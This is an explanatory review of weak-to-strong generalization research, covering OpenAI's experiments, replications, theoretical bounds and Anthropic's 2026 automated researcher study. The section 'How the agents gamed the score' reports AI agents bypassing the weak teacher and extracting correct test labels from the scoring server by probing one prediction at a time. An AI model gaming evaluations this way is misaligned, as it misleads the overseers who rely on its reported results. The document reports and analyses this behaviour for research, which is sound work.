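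The method amplifies the student's existing predictions, so it works only if those predictions are mostly right. It made small students slightly worse, and Burns and Izmailov report negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk from the week the paper came out, Burns said that about three quarters of language tasks showed large improvements.

It also uses outside information, namely that the researchers had balanced the datasets between "yes" and "no" answers. The threshold $t$ moves so that exactly half of each batch of questions counts as "yes". This adjustment made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. With unbalanced data, a developer would have to estimate the right proportion from the teacher's imperfect labels. It is also unclear how to extend the balancing to tasks with many possible answers, such as writing.

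### Smaller steps and better stopping

Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess puzzles, where students did well only if the teacher was not much weaker than they were. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the strong student. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

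Stopping training at the right moment would also have helped. PGR on the language tasks was about 15 points higher when the student was most accurate on the correct labels than at the end of training. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer who needed a weak teacher wouldn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gave only about a third of the benefit.

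Most of the other methods tested gave no consistent improvement. These included stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple), updating only a small part of the student, and training methods designed for noisy labels. Keeping only the labels that the teacher was most sure of helped when the teacher's labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Why was reward modelling so hard?

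A reward model acts as a judge, and in OpenAI's reward-modeling experiment, strong students closed very little of the gap between their weak teachers' accuracy and their own ceiling. All the accuracies in the paper's chart for this task lie between about 60% and 72%, so even the best models often failed to match the human labels. If a teacher scores 62% and the student's ceiling is 70%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 10% means the student scores 62.8%, less than one point above its teacher.

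The confidence loss worked well on the language tasks but didn't help here. In the conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues (2024) suggest that base models may have no clear internal notion of which of two responses is better. A base model's training text contains plenty about whether statements are true, but gives it much less reason to learn what makes a good chatbot response.

To make the task more familiar, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the bad responses, with the human ratings removed. They then trained it on the weak teacher's labels as before. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the ceiling the same extra training. Using the correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR to between 30% and 40%. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student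 may have learned something from them that a developer without a stronger model couldn't supply.

The "correct" labels in this task are human preferences, so a model loses a point for catching an error that people missed, as on RubricBench. That may have hidden some real improvement, but it can't explain why the ceiling model scored so much higher than the student on the same test.

Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these reward models. The medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes during training, so a reward model that is slightly more accurate than its teacher on a fixed test might still be a poor one to train against.

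Results with newer open models are better but erratic. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested one teacher-student pair of Llama models and one of Qwen models on six public preference datasets. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and model family. The confidence loss did better than plain training in only six. The Llama models had already been trained as assistants, which may have helped in the same way as OpenAI's extra training on conversations.

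Their results also show that PGR can be very misleading when the gap between teacher and ceiling is tiny. One Qwen student beat its teacher by 0.82 percentage points and had a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher.

Le and colleagues argue that such gains often fail to carry over to other preference datasets, but their own table is more encouraging. When they tested the plainly trained students on other datasets in the same broad category as their training data, the students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 cases, though sometimes by very little. The students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on these datasets, compared with 1.0 on the dataset they were trained on. But the researchers attribute only about 1.2 points of that shortfall to the weak labels. Most of it came from the change of dataset and would have remained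 with correct labels.

### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It set aside four of its 25 datasets, on which all three models were almost perfect. The student beat its teacher on each of the other 21, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

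The attempts to strengthen it mostly failed:

- The researchers had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.
- They tried two other ways of favouring confident predictions. One penalised uncertainty directly, and the other trained only on questions the student was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain training.
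- They fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used them to make predictions, remove doubtful labels or replace the labels altogether. These classifiers occasionally helped but did badly on many datasets.

The confidence loss came closest to working. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the two methods were equally likely to win. But two tests that account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Where the confidence loss did worse, the gap was probably larger than in most of its wins.

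EleutherAI's finding is consistent with OpenAI's result, because the confidence loss also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments at about these model sizes. The loss produced large gains when the student was far larger than the teacher, and EleutherAI didn't test such a gap.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That could be true even where the ceiling scores higher, since correct labels can also teach a model new things. The ceiling would then overstate what elicitation alone could achieve, and a PGR below 1 wouldn't necessarily mean that a better method could recover the rest.

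EleutherAI also points out that the methods that work vary so much between tasks and model sizes that a developer would need some trusted labels to check the result. Weak supervision can reduce the number of trusted labels a developer needs, but it doesn't eliminate the need for them.

### Two ways the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make their results too optimistic.

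One limitation of the experiment is that the strong student may have already been trained on examples of people doing the task well. GPT-4's training text probably included science questions much like those in the test, along with human answers. A model with abilities beyond any human's couldn't have learned them from human examples, and they might be harder to bring out with weak labels.

The researchers checked this with image recognition. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, labelled photographs for two newer models that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. These are PGRs of 58% and 42%, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen human answers. But people can easily check what a photograph shows, so the test provides little evidence about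 abilities that nobody can check.

The other difference is that human mistakes may be easier to copy. GPT-4 had no particular reason to learn what mistakes a GPT-2-level model makes, and the larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than the smaller ones did. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, the model could easily learn to give them.

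To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every question in a line such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match the labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students were as large as before and the labels no less accurate, but almost all of the improvement over the teacher disappeared once the teacher's errors were easy to predict.

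## Why a student can outperform its teacher, and when it cannot

In OpenAI's experiment, the strong student trained only on its weak teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and still usually became more accurate than the teacher. Whether this happens depends on how many mistakes the teacher makes and what kind they are.

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 80% of the time. Reviews that express the same opinion already lie close together in the student's internal representation, whatever their wording. For simplicity, assume the student gives each group of similar reviews the label the teacher used most often in that group.

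If the teacher's errors are random, the student learns the majority label in each group of reviews. That label is right 94% of the time in a group of five and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 25. The student never identifies the wrong labels, but the errors have no pattern for it to learn.

Now suppose the teacher mislabels the longest fifth of the reviews and gets all the others right. It is still right 80% of the time, but the student can represent length too, so it can match every label by reversing its answer on the longest reviews. Training on more labels only teaches it that rule more reliably. It ends up agreeing with its teacher on every review, so it is also right 80% of the time.

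Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on science questions. Each student was a simple classifier that used the internal features of a GPT-4-family model. Each teacher used only some of those features, so a student could reproduce any teacher exactly. The students barely improved on these teachers. When the researchers instead used correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teachers' accuracy, the students did much better than their labels. The researchers then added random flips to the labels of one of the limited teachers. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had averaged out the flips but kept the teacher's own mistakes.

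### When disagreeing with the teacher is an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that makes this precise for tasks with numerical answers. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$. Then

$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \;\leq\; d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

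The last term is the *misfit*, which is how much the trained student still disagrees with its teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The result makes no assumption about how the teacher goes wrong, but it assumes a good deal about the student:

- Training minimises squared error.
- The student is able to represent the truth.
- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network.
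- It finds the function in that set that is closest to the teacher, which in general takes unlimited labels.

The proof treats every possible predictor as a point, with $d$ as squared distance. The functions the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth, and the teacher usually lies outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. At that point, the lines to the teacher and the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth, and rearranging gives the bound.

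In the simplest case, the region is a horizontal line with the truth on it. The teacher's error of 0.20 has a horizontal part of 0.12 and a vertical part of 0.08. The student can't leave the line, so it drops the vertical part and keeps an error of 0.12. The teacher that mislabels long reviews is a point on the line. The student can match it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

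A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but can use the theorem to estimate the student's gain from it only if the student is the stronger model. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their two models, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, which left the eight-layer network with a worse representation than the two-layer one. In this theory, the stronger model is the one with the better representation of the task, which need not be the larger model.

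### What fails when the assumptions do

The truth may lie outside what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact accounting for a linear student that finds the best fit:

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent}$$

$A$ is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. In the example above, $A$ is zero and the student's error is 0.12. If $A$ were 0.10, the student's error would be 0.22, above the teacher's 0.20. The student outperforms its teacher only if $A$ is smaller than the part of the teacher's error that the student does not copy.

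The more general theorem of Charikar and colleagues allows for imperfect representation and a limited number of labels, but it adds error terms that can be large. The term for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. On three datasets of molecular properties, the simple bound was below the student's actual error for all 24 teachers they tried. Some of the bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. In one case the bound was −0.89 and the actual error was 1.39.

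The bound worked better for ranking teachers. Picking the teacher with the lowest bound gave the best student on two of the three datasets. But calculating the bound requires the teacher's true error, so this use needs some correct labels.

Convexity fails whenever training adjusts a whole neural network, because one network of the same size generally cannot compute the average of two networks' outputs. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex students on synthetic data and found that the gain still tracked the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. For non-convex classifiers, they let the student be a weighted average of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as $k$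 grows.

This brings the theory closer to OpenAI's experiment, but OpenAI calculated PGR from accuracy. A student can lower its cross-entropy by assigning better probabilities without answering more questions correctly.

### Correcting labels and covering new cases

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the student's gain over its teacher through similarity between examples. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

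A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring all the others. It then repeats every mistake the teacher makes and has no basis for labeling a review that contains neither word. A student that works from sentence embeddings, which represent meaning, can't isolate the two words so easily. Suppose one review calls a film "an incredible waste of time" and another calls it "a horrible waste of time". The teacher labels the first positive and the second negative. A student that treats the two reviews alike can copy the wrong label on the first only by getting the second wrong.

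For this to work, mislabelled reviews need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues measure this with an *expansion* constant $c$. Any sufficiently large set containing a share $s$ of the correctly labelled reviews must have paraphrases among more than a share $cs$ of the mislabelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate within a class, which the theory requires to be below one half. If the student nearly always gives paraphrases the same answer, and fits the teacher's labels closely enough, then roughly

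$$\text{student's error} \;\leq\; \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Disagreement with the teacher raises Lang and colleagues' bound but lowers Charikar and colleagues'. The two results are compatible. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student has found the best fit in a set containing the truth, so any remaining disagreement must come from teacher errors that the student couldn't copy. Lang and colleagues allow for any sufficiently consistent student, so some disagreements may be the student's own mistakes.

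They tested the explanation on IMDb film reviews. The table shows the result for the worst student from five training runs, along with a bound from a tighter version of the formula.

| True sentiment | Expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error on reviews the teacher didn't label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

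The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted both outcomes. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, because many of them resemble labelled ones. This is weak evidence for the theory in general, since it comes from one dataset and a two-word rule. The researchers could also only estimate the expansion with a heuristic search.

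The requirement that the teacher be right more than half the time matters a great deal when the teacher has a gap in its knowledge. For example, a teacher whose rule is to correct the whole bicarbonate deficit at once would approve 780 mEq in every paraphrase of the question. A mislabelled case would then have only mislabelled neighbours, and a student that treats similar cases alike would spread the error.

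Coverage has the same limit. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones, perhaps because few easy puzzles closely resemble them, though nobody has measured the similarity.

### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

If a student filters out some kinds of error and inherits others, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. Suppose again that the student can represent the truth. One teacher has an error of 0.20, of which the student can represent 0.12. Another has an error of 0.30, of which the student can represent only 0.05. The student ends up with an error of 0.12 if it learns from the first teacher and 0.05 if it learns from the second, even though the second is less accurate.

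Li and Cai prove that the size of the teachers' errors and the way those errors overlap are not enough to predict how well the student will do. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error.

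Comparing the teachers' predictions can't show whether a student will do better or worse than its teacher. Each prediction is the truth plus the teacher's error, so adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every teacher's error leaves all the predictions unchanged. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each teacher makes the same predictions in both, even on unlimited data. Training on the first teacher's labels makes the student worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts.

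A few correct labels can resolve this, because a developer deciding how to weight $m$ teachers needs to estimate at most $m-1$ unknown numbers from them, however large the student is. With four teachers, that is at most three numbers.

The theory covers only squared error and a single linear student, and its experiments are synthetic. Among simulated teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real teachers show a similar pattern.

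### Why more labels can remove the gain

In the example with scattered errors, more labels always helped. That example assumes the errors are independent, but a trained model is a fixed function that gives the same wrong answer whenever it is given the same question. With enough labels, a student may be able to reconstruct that function, including its mistakes.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse how a student can outperform its teacher in a setting where the student has no advantage. Teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy examples, and the student learns from $m$ new inputs that the teacher has labelled.

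If the model has 1,000 parameters, 1,000 teacher-labelled inputs are normally enough to solve for all of them, and the student becomes an exact copy of its teacher. With fewer labels, the student can recover only part of the teacher. It does better than the teacher if that part contains proportionally more of the teacher's knowledge than of its noise, which may happen. With very few labels, it typically recovers too little of the teacher to improve on it. The best number of labels is therefore somewhere between very few and 1,000, although for some kinds of data any number below 1,000 gives an improvement, and for others two separate ranges do.

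Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than their teachers. When the number of features limits what the student can copy, additional labels improve the student rather than harm it. Either labels or features can set this limit, whichever is scarcer, and the other can then increase freely.

A 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the gain disappeared once the student had seen too many teacher-labelled examples. This pattern also fits OpenAI's finding that students often peaked early in training and then got worse. A developer can't use the theory to find where the peak is for a real language model.

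### What pretraining contributes

In most of these accounts, the student starts with a useful representation of the task, which a language model gets from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pretraining. The teachers were one-billion-parameter models from the same families, and the task was to predict which responses people or a model had judged more helpful or harmless.

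Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to outperform the teacher. Students built on later checkpoints did steadily better, until performance levelled off. On the harmlessness data, a checkpoint's success as a student correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read concepts from its internal activations ($R^2$ of about 0.90). Part of that correlation is unsurprising, because each student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen checkpoint.

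Yao and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that a student without pretraining learns almost nothing even from correct labels. A pretrained student starts close enough to the right answer for weak labels to move it closer, up to a limit that depends partly on the teacher's bias. They conclude that pretraining is essential. But their proof assumes a task too hard to learn from scratch with the available data, which largely amounts to assuming that pretraining is needed. Zeinalpour and Najafi's students outperform their teachers without pretraining.

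*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student that can identify the small set of directions in its representation that are relevant to a task, but not which direction is right. If the relevant set has size $s$, the student needs on the order of $s^{3/2}$ weak labels to find the right direction. For inputs with $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions and $s = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 labels, compared with at least 10,000 for a learner that has to search all the dimensions.

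The student uses the weak labels here to find the relevant part of what it already knows. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error will be roughly as low as the teacher's, so it doesn't show the student becoming more accurate than its teacher on the task. The student still benefits because it learns the task efficiently and keeps its other abilities, some of which the same model loses in ordinary fine-tuning.

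### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

Finding the right direction among familiar ones is close to elicitation, whereas learning a fact that appears nowhere in the model is teaching. The two can look identical from outside, since accuracy may start low and end high in both. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling them apart by how much information a model absorbs on the way. Their measure is

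$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on new examples at the end. The sum records how surprising the labels were during training, and the second term removes the surprise that remains afterwards.

Suppose two models each see 100 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per label, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first identifies the task after five examples, so its total loss is 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 bits, and its EDL is 14.5 − 100 × 0.1 = 4.5 bits. The second improves evenly throughout, for a total of about 55 bits and an EDL of about 45. Both reach the same final performance, but the second needed about ten times as much information from the labels.

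Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show why the amounts can differ so much. One well-chosen example can rule out all but the right rule if a model already holds several candidates, but a model that has to learn many separate concepts needs examples of each. With 100 equally common concepts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to see every one. Random labels contribute nothing in either case, because they contain no pattern that carries over to new examples.

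Their framework doesn't deal with weak teachers specifically, but it suggests why elicitation suits such teachers. Labels that are right 80% of the time are easily enough to identify the correct rule among a few. Teaching 100 concepts, however, requires labels that are mostly right on each concept, and a weak teacher's errors are likely to be concentrated on the concepts it hasn't learned.

The argument that a policy can't exceed the writer of its rubric can therefore fail where training only has to bring out what the policy already knows. The theories differ on whether the student must have the relevant knowledge from the start. Yao and colleagues and Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining supplies at least part of it. Zeinalpour and Najafi don't assume this, and Awano and Suzuki cite work by Oh and colleagues in which a nonlinear student with no pretraining learns from a linear teacher.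 In those cases the student can learn something new, in that it ends up with a better predictor than either model had before. But the improvement comes from filtering noise or from regularities in the inputs that the student can represent better. None of this would give a model the figure of 150 mEq if neither its pretraining nor its labels contained it.

Rubrics may also be a harder case than the labels in these theorems. A missing criterion affects every response to a prompt in the same way, so the errors it causes are more like those from the rule about long reviews than like random mistakes. They can average out only across prompts, and only if other rubrics include the missing criterion. The theorems also assume that the student fits a fixed set of labels, so they don't cover reward hacking.

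## Anthropic's 2026 search for better weak-to-strong methods

The theory explains why a student can outperform its teacher, but researchers still have to find good training methods by trial and error. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had handed much of this search to AI agents. Nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model looked for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter teacher. Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A PGR of 0 means the student performs as well as its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as a student trained on correct labels. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97.

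The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. Anthropic tried another of their methods on a production model and found no statistically significant gain.

### The task and the four earlier methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot responses, which is essentially reward modelling. OpenAI's students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modelling. Training used two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included pairs from two other benchmarks.

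The researchers tuned four methods from earlier work:

- Plain training uses all the teacher's labels.
- Confident-label training uses only the labels the teacher was surest of.
- Unsupervised elicitation trains the student from its own initial answers instead of the teacher's labels.
- Critic training uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

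Each agent could write code, train models and share its findings with the others on a forum. A separate server held the correct test labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The researchers gave every agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' PGR.

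The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison with the two researchers shows what a large search can achieve, but it wasn't on equal terms because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

### The methods that worked best

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The 0.97 method isn't among them, but one that reached 0.93 is.

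| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Favours labels that match a pattern in the student's own activations, then makes the student's verdicts more consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Corrects labels using the untrained student's opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that best fit the student's representation of the data | 0.75 |
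| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on examples from which the student learns least | 0.62 |

The 0.93 method starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of finding what a model "thinks" without any labels. It works as follows:

1. The student reads each pair of responses in both orders. A simple classifier, trained on the student's internal activations, looks for a pattern that gives a confident verdict and reverses when the order is reversed.
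2. The classifier can separate the responses into two groups but can't tell which group is better. The method chooses the reading that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
3. Pairs on which the classifier and the teacher agree get a high weight, and the others get very little. The student then trains on a sample drawn according to these weights.
4. The method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves in the direction that makes its verdicts more confident and consistent. This step uses no labels either.
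5. The whole process runs 16 times from different random starting points. The final prediction is an average that leaves out the most extreme results.

For step 4, let $p_1$ be the probability the student gives to the first response being better, and $p_2$ the same probability after the two responses swap places. The method tries to raise the average of

$$\big(1 - |p_1 - (1 - p_2)|\big)\,|2p_1 - 1|$$

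A student that puts 90% on one response in both orders has $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, and scores 0.8. A student that puts 90% on whichever response comes first scores only 0.16. But the formula rewards consistency even when the rule being applied is bad, so a student that always picks the longer response with complete confidence gets a perfect score of 1.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in CCS and similar methods. On a dataset of political claims, most of the methods tested picked up the claims' political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. The paper didn't test weak-to-strong training. The agents' method has some protection because it discounts pairs on which the classifier and the teacher disagree, but that won't help if the teacher also prefers long responses.

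The EM (expectation–maximisation) posterior method treats each weak label as evidence rather than as the correct answer. Before any training, it prompts the student to choose the better response in each pair, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of pair and combines the teacher's labels with the student's choices by Bayes' rule.

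Suppose the untrained student puts 70% on response A, but the teacher chooses B. On pairs like this one, the teacher says B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.61$$

so the new label leans towards A, against the teacher. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method uses its improved predictions to correct them again.

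The simpler methods also gave surprising results. The MDL curriculum scored 0.68 by training first on the teacher's confident labels and then, with smaller updates, on all of them. The researchers had already tried confident-label training and plain training, and neither scored above 0.23. The order of training may matter a great deal, or a week may have been too short to tune the earlier methods well.

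### How the agents gamed the score

Agents got some of their high scores without using weak supervision. On the mathematics task, which was to decide whether a solution was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others.

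Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their prediction for only one test question at a time and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But nobody on the team had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. In mathematics and coding, a separate test set didn't expose methods that relied on quirks of the data, because they also scored well on test questions from other sources. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to game.

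Lucky results are harder to exclude. The agents could submit as often as they liked. In the most extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the best and used it to train the next generation. Suppose the accuracy of equally good models has a standard deviation of about one point, and the ceiling is 15 points above the teacher. The best of 100 such models would be about 2.5 points above the average, which would add 0.17 to its PGR. Luck on that scale could inflate the 0.97 result but couldn't explain the whole rise from 0.23. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

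Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* as an example of agents optimising against a metric while people judge whether the metric is still meaningful. They argue that this leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The researchers in this experiment could inspect the code and understand the tricks, but that may become harder as agents produce more complicated work.

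### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding tasks. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

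These results make it unlikely that the best method worked only because of a quirk in the chat data. But every test used the same teacher and student models, so the results don't show whether the method works with other pairs.

For the production trial, the researchers used the EM posterior method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on chat preferences. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the two responses were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the untrained student gives response A only 52% instead of 70%, the combined probability of A falls to 42%, and the label stays B, the teacher's choice.

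Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet, EM posterior, as the agents' "most effective", but its PGR was 0.78, while another method reached 0.97. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the 0.97 method.

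### Why gains fail to carry over

A training method can fail on a new model, as in the Sonnet trial. A student can also learn well from its teacher and then do badly on new data. This matters for a reward model because the policy it trains will produce responses unlike any in the original dataset.

Searching against a single benchmark makes this more likely. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to make small models safer, without a weak teacher. One team optimised its score on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same trained model closed 2.0% of the distance on one and scored worse than before training on the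 other (−11.9%). When agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once, their best methods improved results on an unseen benchmark for all ten safety problems studied.

The preference experiments of Le and colleagues show how much a score on the training dataset can mislead someone choosing between weak-to-strong methods. The table gives the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets in Anthropic's study.

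| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| ANCHOR | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would reject the confidence loss, although it beats plain training by a wide margin on the other two datasets.

The researchers' own remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalises the student when its internal activations on a response move too far from the copy's. The idea is that the original model already has a broad representation of what makes a response good, which training on one dataset can distort. Across all their experiments, the student scored an average of 5.5 points below the ceiling on other datasets with ANCHOR, compared with 6.4 without it.

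Even with ANCHOR, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the strength of the penalty didn't fix this.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, plain training often left the student worse than its weak teachers. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each while training the student. In tests on images, text classification and preferences, RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on changed data and did at least as well as existing methods on familiar data.

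RAVEN also gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. This is useful if some teachers perform much better than others on the new data, but it can't help much if they all make the same mistake. It may also favor the wrong teacher, because in Li and Cai's theory a student doesn't always learn most from the most accurate one.

### Learning which weak labels to believe

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a method for deciding how far to trust each label, rather than each teacher as in RAVEN. The method needs a set of questions with known correct answers, which can come from a different dataset than the one the student will train on. The teacher answers these questions, and a small neural network learns to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each answer is right. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new, unlabelled questions, and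 the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns use the same number of training examples.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
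| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
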